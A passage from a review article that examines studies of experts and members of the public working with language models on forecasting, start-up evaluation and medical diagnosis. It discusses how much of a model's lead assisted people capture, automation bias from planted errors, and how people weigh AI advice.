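An equal-weight average of that investor's ranking and Gemini's scored 0.67, which is better than the investor's 0.45 but worse than Gemini's 0.74. Averaging a strong ranking with a weaker one usually gives a score between the two unless they make different mistakes. The three published correlations imply that the investor's ranking had a correlation of about 0.58 with Gemini's. By a rough calculation, the investor's ranking therefore contained almost no useful information that Gemini's lacked, and even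 the best possible weighting would have beaten Gemini alone by less than 0.01. The only pair that did beat Gemini alone was Gemini and GPT-5 Mini, at 0.77, and that gain could easily be chance.

The researchers warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a person with the final say over a better model adds noise and lowers accuracy. Their data are consistent with that warning, but the experiment didn't test it. An investor who could read Gemini's ranking might have kept most of it and changed two or three places for good reasons, or might have made it less accurate. The researchers acknowledge that people and models could still gain from working together during the forecast.

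The tournament also covers only one market. A second round, which tested only the models on 26 other projects, gave somewhat lower correlations, and Gemini and the GPT-5 models were again among the best. But some other results are odd. Anthropic's Claude models ranked near the bottom among the models, although they do well on most tests, and a small version of Google's Gemma beat a much larger one. An investment firm that had to choose a model in advance might not have chosen the winner.

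The summaries probably favored the models too. Investors normally watch a demonstration, look into the founders and ask questions, and Kickstarter backers see pictures and videos. Some of the investors' skill may lie in using that sort of information. A Kickstarter campaign also ends within weeks, and the amount it raises doesn't show whether the product was delivered or the company survived.

### Does a conversation with the model help?

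Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim (2026), in *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, let people talk to a model before making a prediction. The 348 participants came from an online panel and had all held jobs with some responsibility for business strategy. They watched pitch videos for two start-ups from 2023, listed the pros and cons of each, and predicted which would be more successful. One start-up, which sold a water bottle with a filter, reached its funding goal, delivered on time and got its product on sale elsewhere. The other, which sold a charging and storage unit for power sockets, did none of these.

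The experiment randomized which participants had a chatbot based on GPT-4o and which had a three-minute limit for each evaluation. The chatbot had transcripts of the videos and was instructed to offer pros and cons from strategic categories such as costs and market size.

| | Picked the right start-up without the chatbot | With the chatbot | Categories considered without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
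| No time limit | 62% | 66% | 4.1 | 9.4 |
| Time limit | 54% | 65% | 3.2 | 4.2 |

The chatbot broadened people's thinking, especially when they had no time limit. In that case, the share of their points about matters other than customers and marketing, such as costs or competitors, rose from 17% to 42%. But people using the chatbot also reported more information overload, felt less ownership of their lists and remembered fewer of the points they had written themselves.

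Kanis and colleagues found no significant improvement in the predictions, but their results don't rule one out. Averaged over the two time conditions, people with the chatbot picked the winner about 7 percentage points more often, with a rough 95% interval from −3 to 17. When people instead rated each start-up's chance of success, the difference almost disappeared. The researchers also removed 62 people after random assignment, including 13 who had the chatbot but didn't use it, which could have biased the comparison.

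The bigger problem is that the experiment contains only one prediction. More participants would give a better estimate of how often people choose the water bottle, but not of how well they predict the success of start-ups in general. If the water bottle company had had factory problems, the same choices would have counted as mistakes.

How people used the chatbot may also explain the modest result. In a sample of 347 messages, 159 asked for pros and cons and 187 asked about facts such as price or weight. People used it to collect considerations and then had to decide how much each one mattered, whereas the models in the Kickstarter tournament did that weighing themselves. A longer list of considerations doesn't help much if the person can't tell which ones predict success, and the managers in the tournament were not good at that. The researchers didn't ask GPT-4o to choose between the two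 start-ups, so there is no model-alone score to compare.

### A purpose-built assistant

In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better-designed assistant would get people to think harder. In December 2024, they asked an online panel of 976 managers to plan a technology start-up that would halve restaurant food waste within five years. Each manager wrote a first draft alone, then revised it alone, with an ordinary GPT-4o chatbot, or with a purpose-built assistant called Aristotle.

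Aristotle also ran on GPT-4o, but it sorted people's messages, sending requests for a plan to a component that drafted business theories with explicit causes and effects, and requests for guidance to one that coached. This version had three of the full design's ten components. Both chat windows looked the same and carried the name Aristotle, so people's expectations couldn't explain any difference.

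Two experts rated every draft without knowing what help, if any, each manager had used. For each group, the table shows the rise in results between drafts minus the rise for managers who revised alone.

| Change compared with revising alone | GPT-4o chatbot | Aristotle |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' rating of the plan (1–5) | +0.26 | −0.03 |
| Experts' estimate of its chance of success | +6.2 points | −0.9 points |
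| Manager's own estimate of its chance of success | +1.7 points | +3.3 points |

The ordinary chatbot improved the plans a little. Aristotle didn't improve them on average, but it made managers more optimistic about them. Even before getting any help, managers gave their plans an average 63% chance of success. Nobody built any of these start-ups, so the true chances are unknown, but a 63% chance of halving restaurant food waste with a new company seems far too high.

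The effects differed between users. Among the 184 people with at least ten years of managerial experience, Aristotle raised the experts' rating by 0.42 points. Among the 113 with PhDs, it produced no clear gain in quality, yet their own estimates of success rose by 8.4 points. Camuffo and colleagues looked for an explanation in the chat logs and conclude that experienced managers used Aristotle to evaluate and refine their ideas, while PhD holders tended to hand over the whole task. About 64% of the PhD holders who had Aristotle sent it only one question, compared with 34% of those who had the ordinary chatbot.

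The same design had different effects on different people, so Csaszar and colleagues overstate the case when they cite this experiment as evidence that an assistant's design determines whether people evaluate or delegate. The contrast between experienced managers and PhD holders is also weaker than it sounds, because requests to evaluate or refine made up 36% of each group's messages to Aristotle. The groups differ in how that share compares with other users', which is a less direct sign of who was thinking critically.

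The gain for experienced managers is also barely significant (p = 0.046), and it is one of many comparisons across groups and outcomes. The researchers write that these managers improved "without confidence inflation", but their confidence in their plans rose by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, more than the 0.23 for Aristotle users overall. Perhaps the researchers mean that better plans justified the rise. They rightly call the experiment exploratory, and a direct test of this gain would need a larger trial with enough experienced managers.

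### Lawyers, investors and intelligence analysts

None of these experiments gave a model to practising lawyers, financial analysts or intelligence analysts and checked whether their judgments were right. For law, Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Choi and Schwarcz, in which the weakest law students did far better on exams with a model's help, while the strongest did worse. But in the shoe tasks, both weaker and stronger consultants improved with GPT-4, though the weaker ones improved more.

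The pattern was different again for small business owners in Kenya. Dell'Acqua and colleagues report that Otis and co-authors found no overall effect of a model's advice on these owners, because the stronger ones benefited and the weaker ones tended to do worse. One possible reason for the difference is that a student taking an exam is given the question to answer, whereas an owner has to decide which of several suggestions to act on. If so, the advice would be most useful to people who already had good business judgment.

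The three Kickstarter investors were the closest to financial professionals in these experiments, and they worked without a model. Their task resembled the early stage of venture investing, when someone sorts through many short proposals, and a model working alone may do that well. An intelligence analyst's work can be more like the consultants' case. If one report in a thick file contradicts all the others and is right, a fluent summary of the file could make her less likely to find it.

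## How often does the model alone beat the assisted expert, and is the comparison fair?

Seven studies measured all three conditions on one scale, and in all seven the model alone had the highest average score. Earlier sections cover six of them. The seventh, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), gave 70 American physicians a customised version of GPT-4 and the same six vignettes as the 2024 diagnosis trial. Some physicians saw the model's analysis before answering, and the others answered first.

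One way to compare the studies is to ask how much of the model's lead people managed to capture:

share captured = (assisted − unaided) / (model alone − unaided)

The credit analyst in the invented example scored 60 alone and 72 with help from a model that scored 80, so she closed 12 points of the 20-point gap, or 60%. People who exactly match a stronger model close 100% of the gap, and anything above that is synergy.

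| Study | Participants | Model | Unaided | Assisted | Model alone | Share captured | Scored against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 50 physicians | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 13% | Rubric |
| Everett and colleagues, model first | 27 physicians | Customised GPT-4 | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% | Rubric |
| Everett and colleagues, physician first | 43 physicians | Customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82% | 87% | 57% | Rubric |
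| Goh and colleagues, treatment | 92 physicians | GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% | Rubric |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 97, mostly kidney specialists | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% | Case diagnosis |
| Li and colleagues | 27 intermediate orthopaedic physicians | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.2% | 68.8% | 90% | 56% | Case diagnosis |
| Li and colleagues | 15 senior orthopaedic physicians | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.7% | 83.3% | 90% | 79% | Case diagnosis |
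| Huang and colleagues | 5 junior hormone specialists | PULSE | 34.6% | 47.6–56.1% | 57.3% | 57–95% | Case diagnosis |
| Ming (lower is better) | 77 students and local adults | Four models | 14.7 | 13.6 | 5.5 | 12% | Real outcomes |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 13 family physicians | GPT-4o | 62.3% | 74.6% | No clear difference from physicians | – | Case diagnosis |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | 373 consultants | GPT-4 | 84.5% | 65% | Not scored | – | Case answer |

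The first row uses the adjusted differences (2 of 16 points) because subtracting one group's median from another's can misstate the difference between them. Medians also complicate Everett and colleagues' trial, where the abstract gives GPT-4's score as 90%, which is about its median, while the physicians' scores are means. The 87% in the results section is apparently GPT-4's mean, so it is the better match. Using 90% instead would lower the shares to 66% and 45%.

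The model's lead over the assisted group was not always meaningful. In the treatment trial it was less than a point, and Everett and colleagues also found no significant difference. The tie in the treatment trial shows only augmentation, because the assisted physicians did not outperform the model alone, though Medical Economics' *AI chatbots enhance physician decision making but don't replace it* takes it as a sign of synergy between physicians and AI.

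The last two rows are cases where the model didn't clearly win. Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose their case because GPT-4 would struggle with it, so the model alone probably wasn't ahead of the experts. In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, four hospital doctors diagnosed 80 patients from their records and beat five open models by 16 to 25 percentage points. Those models, such as Meta's Llama 2, are now several generations old, and nobody tested the doctors with a model's help.

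### How exact are these shares?

These shares are much less exact than they look in the table. In the 2024 diagnosis trial, the interval for the gain runs from −4 to 8 points, so even if GPT-4's lead were exactly 16 points, the share could be anywhere from −25% to 50%. The lead is also uncertain (2 to 30 points), because it is based on 18 answers from GPT-4. A rough calculation that includes both uncertainties gives a range of about −50% to 100%. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, rightly calls the model-only comparison exploratory.

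Assuming GPT-4's lead in Everett and colleagues' trial was exactly 12 points, the physicians who saw the model's answer first gained between 39% and 125% of that lead, and the others gained between 33% and 80%. The kidney trial gives a narrower estimate of roughly a third to two thirds. In the treatment trial, the lead could be close to zero, which would make the share meaningless.

Together, the studies make it likely that people who use a model usually gain some, but not all, of its lead over people working without it. They don't establish a typical fraction.

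### Hundreds of experiments, pooled

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's meta-analysis of 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes is the usual source for the claim that people and AI do worse together. On average, the combination beat people alone by a Hedges' g of 0.64 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23 (interval 0.07 to 0.39). On a task with right and wrong answers, a shortfall of 0.23 is roughly the difference between 60% and 50% correct.

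The results behind this average differed by type of task. When people had to choose from a fixed set of options, the combination fell short by 0.27. When they had to create something, such as a text or an image, it was 0.19 ahead, though the interval for that estimate includes zero. Most expert judgment is closer to choosing from fixed options.

Whether the person or the AI was stronger alone mattered more. The combination fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was stronger, but beat both by 0.46 when the person was stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding whose answer to trust, and Malone gives the same explanation in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*.

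The credit analyst example shows why some explanation like this is necessary. She kept 70% of the right answers that only she had and accepted 50% of those that only the model had. If their accuracy were swapped, she would get 80 firms right alone and the model would get 60. Both would be right on 50 firms, only she would be right on 30, and only the model on 10. With the same habits, she would end up with 50 + 21 + 5 = 76 right, fewer than the 80 she would get by ignoring the model. To gain from the weaker model, she would have to be more selective than she was with the stronger one.

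The baseline is slightly unfair to the combination of person and AI because it is the higher of the two scores they got working alone. Both scores are noisy, and the higher one is often inflated by chance. An employer would also have to choose between the person and the AI before seeing the scores. These problems matter when the two are about equally good, but they can't explain much of the combination's shortfall when the AI is far ahead.

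A bigger limitation is that the experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so most of them tested older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers. A later synthesis by the same three researchers covers only generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents searched the literature, selected 420 papers and extracted 1,955 effect sizes. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) but fell short of whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52), which is roughly the difference between 65% and 50% correct.

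The shortfall therefore persists with newer AI. But only 171 of the 1,955 effects, from 54 experiments, include a score for the AI alone, and researchers may be more likely to report that score when the AI does well. Removing outlying experiments shrinks the shortfall to 0.20. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over unaided people, which can be a sign that some disappointing results were not published. The pool also mixes accuracy with speed and creative quality, and experts with students and online workers.

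The agents could also have made mistakes. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and an agent built on a different company's model checked another 30. That agent found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes, but 30 papers is a small sample.

In the older data, the combination showed a gain of 0.46 over the person alone when the person was better than the AI. The newer synthesis doesn't clearly replicate this finding. There, the combination beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was. Both analyses compare different experiments with each other, so other differences between those experiments could explain the results. Still, the newer result is a reason not to count on an expert gaining from a model that is worse than she is.

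### Formulas and the people who overruled them

Long before language models, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared professionals' judgments with simple formulas, on questions such as who would do well in college or reoffend on parole. His 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, reports that the formulas did about as well as the professionals or better in nearly all of them. A formula always gives the same answer when it gets the same facts, which people often fail to do. Csaszar and colleagues conclude from this literature that consistency is valuable in itself.

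Later experiments let people see the formula's answer and overrule it. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), by Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl, describes one in which clinicians had to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their results on a personality test. A formula that added and subtracted five of the test's scores did better than the clinicians. When they could see its answers, they improved a little, but none matched the formula.

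This makes it less likely that the current results are due only to the chat interface or to physicians' inexperience with ChatGPT. It is much weaker evidence on whether language models deserve the same trust as formulas. Researchers could check a formula against thousands of known outcomes before anyone used it. A language model usually hasn't been checked that way on the task it is given, and it may answer differently when someone asks again.

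### The gap is wider for patients

Members of the public fell even further behind the model than experts did. Experts might hold on to their own answers out of professional pride, or because they have real knowledge that conflicts with the model's, but neither explanation works well for the public.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 British adults online. Each read one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, then chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had in mind. The researchers randomly assigned them to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was internet search or their own knowledge.

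Working alone, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, while people using them did so in less than 34.5%. These users also did worse than the control group, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high (1.45 to 2.13). The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

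During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of cases, compared with 95% when they had the full scenario. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important facts. An even larger share of right answers was lost between the conversation and the final answer, because people often left out the right condition even when the model had mentioned it. The models offered an average of 2.2 possibilities per conversation, about a third of them correct, and people's final lists were only slightly more accurate.

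Part of the 60-point gap probably comes from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, which favored longer lists, and people listed only 1.3 conditions on average. The decision about what to do avoids this problem because everyone had to pick one of five options. The gap there is about 12 points or a little more, which is a better estimate of what people lost by having to talk to the model.

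### Had the models already seen the cases?

A model could do well on a published case because its training data included the answer. This is unlikely for the two diagnosis trials, which share vignettes that researchers have kept private since a 1994 study of diagnostic software. Goh and colleagues also replaced some giveaway terms with plain descriptions, such as "purple, red, lacy rash" for livedo reticularis.

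Models are even less likely to have seen the answers in training when the questions are about the future, and they did better than most people on Ming's questions and the Kickstarter projects. The treatment trial's cases are more likely to have been in the training data because they came from a podcast series, but in that trial GPT-4 alone did no better than the physicians who used it.

### Did the researchers write better prompts?

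GPT-4's 16-point lead in the 2024 diagnosis trial partly measures what it can do for someone who has time to work out how to prompt it, as the researchers did.

Everett and colleagues removed most of this difference by building the instructions into their version of GPT-4 and having physicians paste in the whole vignette. The model-alone score comes from a random sample of the answers that physicians in the model-first group received. Those answers scored about 87%, and the physicians who saw them scored 85%. The gap nearly disappeared, which supports the objection. However, these physicians were also more used to chatbots than those in the 2024 trial, and the customised model compared its reasoning with theirs, so better prompting may not be the only reason the gap narrowed.

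The physicians who answered first may have received worse advice than the model-alone score suggests, because GPT-4 was given their answers and tended to repeat them. GPT-4's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of 29 of these cases, compared with 3% of 29 matched cases where GPT-4 went first.

Prompts can't explain the kidney trial, where physicians received finished answers and still ended up 20 points behind.

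### Were the people trying?

Members of the public in Bean and colleagues' study earned £2.25 each for imagining they had symptoms such as a headache. The physicians in the two diagnosis trials received $100 to $200 for an hour spent on up to six difficult cases. Real patients and their doctors have far stronger reasons to get the answer right.

Bean and colleagues, for a different purpose, replaced the human participants with language models, which read the scenario and then consulted the same chatbots. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well above the human rate, so effort or skill probably accounts for some of the human shortfall. But their rate was also far below the 94.9% the models reached alone, so a lot is lost in conversation even when the participant can't get bored. The simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, about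 as often as the models alone.

Better-motivated people have also failed to outperform the model alone. The consultants' performance could affect their bonuses, and the forecasting professionals on Metaculus had three days per question but only matched the bots.

Lack of practice may be a more serious problem than lack of effort. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the first meta-analysis and found that most experiments never told participants whether their answers were right. Those that did showed somewhat more synergy, though the evidence is tentative. When the AI explained its advice, the combination beat both the person alone and the AI alone if people also got feedback, but not without it. People can hardly learn when to trust an adviser if they never find out who was right. But experts in uncertain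 domains rarely find out at work either, so the experiments may be realistic in this respect.

### Do the scoring rules favour models?

Longer answers tended to score higher in the treatment trial. The two diagnosis trials limited this problem by asking for three diagnoses and up to three next steps. The customised GPT-4 produced five diagnoses and seven steps, so the graders counted only the first three of each. That may have lowered its score, because nobody had told it to list the best steps first.

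Automated grading is a separate problem, because a model may give higher scores to answers that sound like its own. Among the main medical trials, this applies mostly to NOHARM. The physicians who graded the diagnosis trials weren't told who wrote each answer, but a grader who has used ChatGPT can often recognise its style. The 2024 graders also agreed only moderately well, with a weighted kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

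Neither problem arises when the answer is a single diagnosis or a number that can later be checked against events. GPT-5 still led by 20 points on the kidney cases, and the models still beat the assisted forecasters in Ming's pilot. Scoring rules may inflate a model's lead in some trials, but they didn't create the pattern of models beating assisted experts.

### Who gathered the facts?

This is the strongest objection, and it applies to more than vignettes. The Kickstarter models read tidy summaries, and the forecasting models answered questions that people had already made precise. Everett and colleagues add that models train on text that includes cases written as vignettes, which may give them an advantage they wouldn't have with a real patient.

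The physicians and the model got the same facts from the same vignettes, which is the usual defence of the comparison and a good one if the trials are treated as tests of reasoning. But the model-alone score doesn't predict how well a model would do without a clinician. The model had no clear lead in the simulated consultations, and models lost much of their accuracy when members of the public supplied the facts. Goh and colleagues warn against reading their result as support for diagnosis without a physician's oversight.

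A hospital can't simply replace assisted physicians, who scored 76%, with GPT-4, which scored 92%, because someone would still have to take the history, examine the patient and write up the case. But it could have a physician do that work and then give the model's diagnosis more weight than the physicians in these trials did.

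## Can experts tell when to follow the model?

Giving a model's answers more weight improves an expert's score only if the model is usually right when the two disagree. But an expert who accepts more advice also accepts more bad advice. Experts therefore need to give advice roughly the right weight overall and to tell good advice from bad in particular cases.

*Under-reliance* means keeping one's own wrong answer when the model's answer is right. *Over-reliance* means giving up one's own right answer for the model's wrong one. Each rate should count only the cases where that mistake is possible:

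- under-reliance rate = wrong answers kept / cases where only the model was right
- over-reliance rate = right answers given up / cases where only the person was right

The credit analyst in the invented example had an under-reliance rate of 50% (15 of 30 firms) and an over-reliance rate of 30% (3 of 10).

Someone who can't tell good advice from bad can lower one rate only by raising the other. If she tosses a coin at every disagreement, both rates are about 50%. If she always follows the model, they are 0% and 100%. The rates add up to about 100% in both cases, so a simple measure of discernment is how far their sum falls below 100%. The analyst's rates add up to 80%, so she had some discernment, but not much.

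### Forty-six physicians and 736 decisions

The dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues is unusual in reporting enough detail to calculate both rates. Most of the 46 physicians had finished their specialist training, and 20 had at least ten years' experience since then. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After giving a first answer, they saw the answer of CORA, an assistant built on Meta's Llama-4 Scout, and the textbook and guideline passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

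The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and spoiled 23 right ones. They kept 498 right answers and left 105 wrong, so their accuracy rose from 70.8% (521 of 736) to 82.6% (608 of 736). The published figures also reveal how often CORA was right:

| Who was right at first | Decisions | Physician right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 473 | 467 |
| Only the physician | 48 | 31 |
| Only CORA | 171 | 110 |
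| Neither | 44 | 0 |
| Total | 736 | 608 |

Physicians took CORA's advice in 64.3% of the cases where only CORA was right, and resisted it in 64.6% of the cases where only they were right. Both error rates were therefore about 35%. But under-reliance cost them 61 right answers and over-reliance only 17, because CORA was the one in the right far more often. (In the other six spoiled answers, physicians abandoned a right answer that CORA had also given. These may have been slips.)

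The physicians had some ability to tell when to follow CORA. In the 219 cases where either the physician or CORA was right, but not both, they followed CORA 58% of the time. If they had followed it at the same rate but at random, they would have had about 22 fewer right answers, so this ability raised their accuracy by roughly 3 percentage points. But copying CORA every time would have given them 644 right answers (87.5%), 36 more than they got. Choosing correctly between their own answer and CORA's every time would have given them 94%.

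The study had no control group, so some physicians might have corrected themselves on a second look even without help. The table suggests this would have been rare, because all 110 corrections came in cases where CORA was right, and physicians corrected none of the 44 wrong answers where CORA was also wrong. But those 44 answers were probably to harder questions, and CORA's wrong answer may have steered physicians away from the right one.

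### When a source seems to support the answer

Physicians relied heavily on the citations. The next table covers the cases where exactly one side was right.

| Physician's view of the cited passages | Followed CORA when it was right | Followed CORA when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 15 of 23 (65.2%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 2 of 25 (8.0%) |

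When a passage seemed to support CORA's answer, physicians followed correct advice 76.9% of the time, compared with 34% when no passage seemed to support it. But they resisted wrong advice only 34.8% of the time (8 of 23) when a passage seemed to support it, compared with 92% (23 of 25) when none did. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence that settles the question. Physicians didn't reliably notice when that evidence was missing.

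The citations were still a useful clue. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians who rated the citations found a supporting passage, and on 65.8% of the others. But physicians treated the presence or absence of support as nearly decisive. In the 75 disagreements where they saw no support, CORA was right in 50 but they followed it in only 19, so more trust would have helped them even there.

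These results rest on small numbers, and the 95% interval for the 34.8% runs from 17% to 53%. The researchers also did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have rated the passages more generously. The rating would then partly reflect the decision to follow CORA rather than cause it. Chanda and colleagues call the estimates observational and propose an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with sources that support them, contradict them or merely match the topic.

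The study may also make ordinary use look better than it is. Physicians had to judge every passage before they could continue, and the relevant sentences were highlighted for them. In practice, a busy clinician might notice only that there is a citation.

### Planting errors on purpose

A good model makes too few mistakes for a small study to show much about how people handle them, but researchers can plant errors in its output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of automation bias (excessive reliance on automated advice) among 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

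Each physician had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could choose whether to look at ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for one group and left the control group's unmodified. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), the vignettes came in random order, so physicians couldn't know which recommendations to doubt. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations.

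| | Error-free recommendations | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three vignettes with error-free advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. So bad advice still misled physicians who had taken the course. The course may have reduced the effect, but the trial can't show that because every participant had taken it.

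The researchers conclude that the errors induced automation bias. That goes a bit further than the design allows, because the trial compares bad advice with good advice, not with no advice. A physician who spotted all three errors, ignored them and worked the cases out alone would probably still have scored below a colleague who got three good recommendations. The lack of good advice in those cases could therefore account for the whole loss. In the earlier Pakistani trial of AI-trained physicians, access to a model raised scores by 27.5 points. If good advice helps that much and bad advice has no effect, errors in half the cases would lower scores by about 14 points, which is the loss this trial found. The two trials may have differed in difficulty, so the match could be a coincidence. A third group with no recommendations would have shown whether the bad advice itself lowered scores.

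*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that also compares right with wrong advice, but accuracy fell so far that the loss of correct suggestions can hardly explain all of it. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Even the inexperienced radiologists would presumably have rated more than one in five correctly without any suggestions.

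Experts can lose more right answers by following bad advice than they gain by following good advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI system's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments they changed their answer to agree with the AI, which corrected 29 errors and introduced 38. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7%, which is those 38 errors divided by all 560 assessments, although most of the assessments gave the experts no chance to make this mistake. The rate therefore can't be compared with the 35% for the dermatology physicians, which counts only cases where the physicians were right and the advice was wrong. Time pressure didn't change the 7% rate, but when experts followed bad advice, their estimates seemed to be further off if they were rushed.

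Explanations don't seem to solve the problem. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised vignette study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased advice lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that physicians often failed to improve or did worse after a biased answer from a language model, and that seeing the model's reasoning didn't help. The intervals in that study are extremely wide. Its physicians did tend to rate the biased answers poorly, which suggests that they sensed a problem, though that wouldn't have been enough to give them the right answer.

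### How far people move

Under-reliance and over-reliance suit answers that are right or wrong. When the answer is a number, researchers usually measure the *weight on advice*, which is how far a person moves from her first estimate toward the advice, as a fraction of the distance between them. Suppose a city manager expects 200 applications for a grant, the model predicts 300, and she settles on 240:

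weight on advice = (240 − 200) / (300 − 200) = 0.4

A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it.

Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, gave 69 people forecasting tasks of this kind as a university course assignment. Participants read a short description, made a forecast, saw one recommendation and made a final forecast. The researchers fixed the recommendations in advance and only labelled them as coming from a city's own AI system ("enterprise AI"), an outside assistant ("personal AI") or a human expert.

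| Label on the advice | Weight fitted to all rounds together (95% interval) | Average of each person's own weight |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 (0.42 to 0.79) | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 (0.36 to 0.70) | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 (0.37 to 0.71) | 0.44 |

The labels made no clear difference. The enterprise AI ranked first on one measure and last on the other, and each label was used with different tasks. The first measure is higher throughout because it gives more influence to rounds where the advice was far from the first forecast, and people may have moved proportionally further in those rounds. When two AI recommendations appeared together, participants still kept about a third of the weight on their own first forecast.

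Are these weights too low? It depends on who is better at the task. In Liu and Sinchaisri's model of a rational forecaster, the right weight on a single piece of advice is

weight = r / (1 + r)

where r is the variance of the person's own errors divided by the variance of the advice's errors. If the two are equally accurate and err independently, r is 1 and the weight should be 0.5. If the advice is typically off by half as much, r is 4 and the weight should be 0.8. A weight of 0.4 is what we would expect from someone who thinks the advice is slightly worse than her own guess. For a specialist consulting a weak model, that would be sensible. For most people in the trials where the model was well ahead, it would be much too low.

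However much weight people give advice, they also need to notice when it is far off. The forecasters with the deliberately bad assistant didn't do this well enough to protect their median forecast from its advice.

### Radiologists compared with an ideal reasoner

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) measured how much weight radiologists gave an AI's advice, as well as a subtler mistake. The study first came out in 2023, before most of the language model trials, and its AI was an image classifier that estimates the probability of various problems from a chest X-ray. In the current version, 227 professional radiologists read old cases with and without the AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. A panel of five chest specialists set the standard for accuracy.

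The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but didn't make them more accurate on average. Their estimates did become more accurate on average when they saw the clinical history, which the AI was not given.

To find out why, the researchers compared the radiologists with an ideal Bayesian, someone who combines pieces of evidence exactly as probability theory requires. The comparison uses odds, the probability that a problem is present divided by the probability that it isn't:

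log(odds with AI) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds without AI)

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's prediction is when the problem is present than when it is absent. For an ideal Bayesian, b and d are both 1. The values that best fit the radiologists were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own reading.

If a radiologist thinks the chance of a problem is 50%, and then sees a prediction that is nine times as likely if the problem is present as if it is absent, an ideal Bayesian would raise the estimate to 90%. A radiologist who gives the prediction a weight of 0.26 would raise it only to 64%.

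The radiologists got worse with AI advice on cases where the AI was unsure. Underweighting good advice can't explain this, because people who move in the right direction, even if not far enough, do no worse than they would with no advice. Agarwal and colleagues attribute it to double-counting. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow on an X-ray and raises her estimate of the chance of a problem. The AI's prediction from the same X-ray is 30%, which is above average for these patients, so she raises her estimate again. But that prediction already takes the shadow into account, so a figure as low as 30% should have reassured her. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, the average radiologist raised her estimate where an ideal Bayesian would have lowered it.

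The researchers estimate that the radiologists adjusted their assessments in the wrong direction in 22.5% of cases. The harm in those cases, and in others where they adjusted too far, cancelled out the benefit in the rest.

The exact weight depends on what the model assumes about radiologists. If it assumes they do account for the overlap between their evidence and the AI's, the AI's weight is 0.53, which is still only about half of what it should be. That version fits the data less well.

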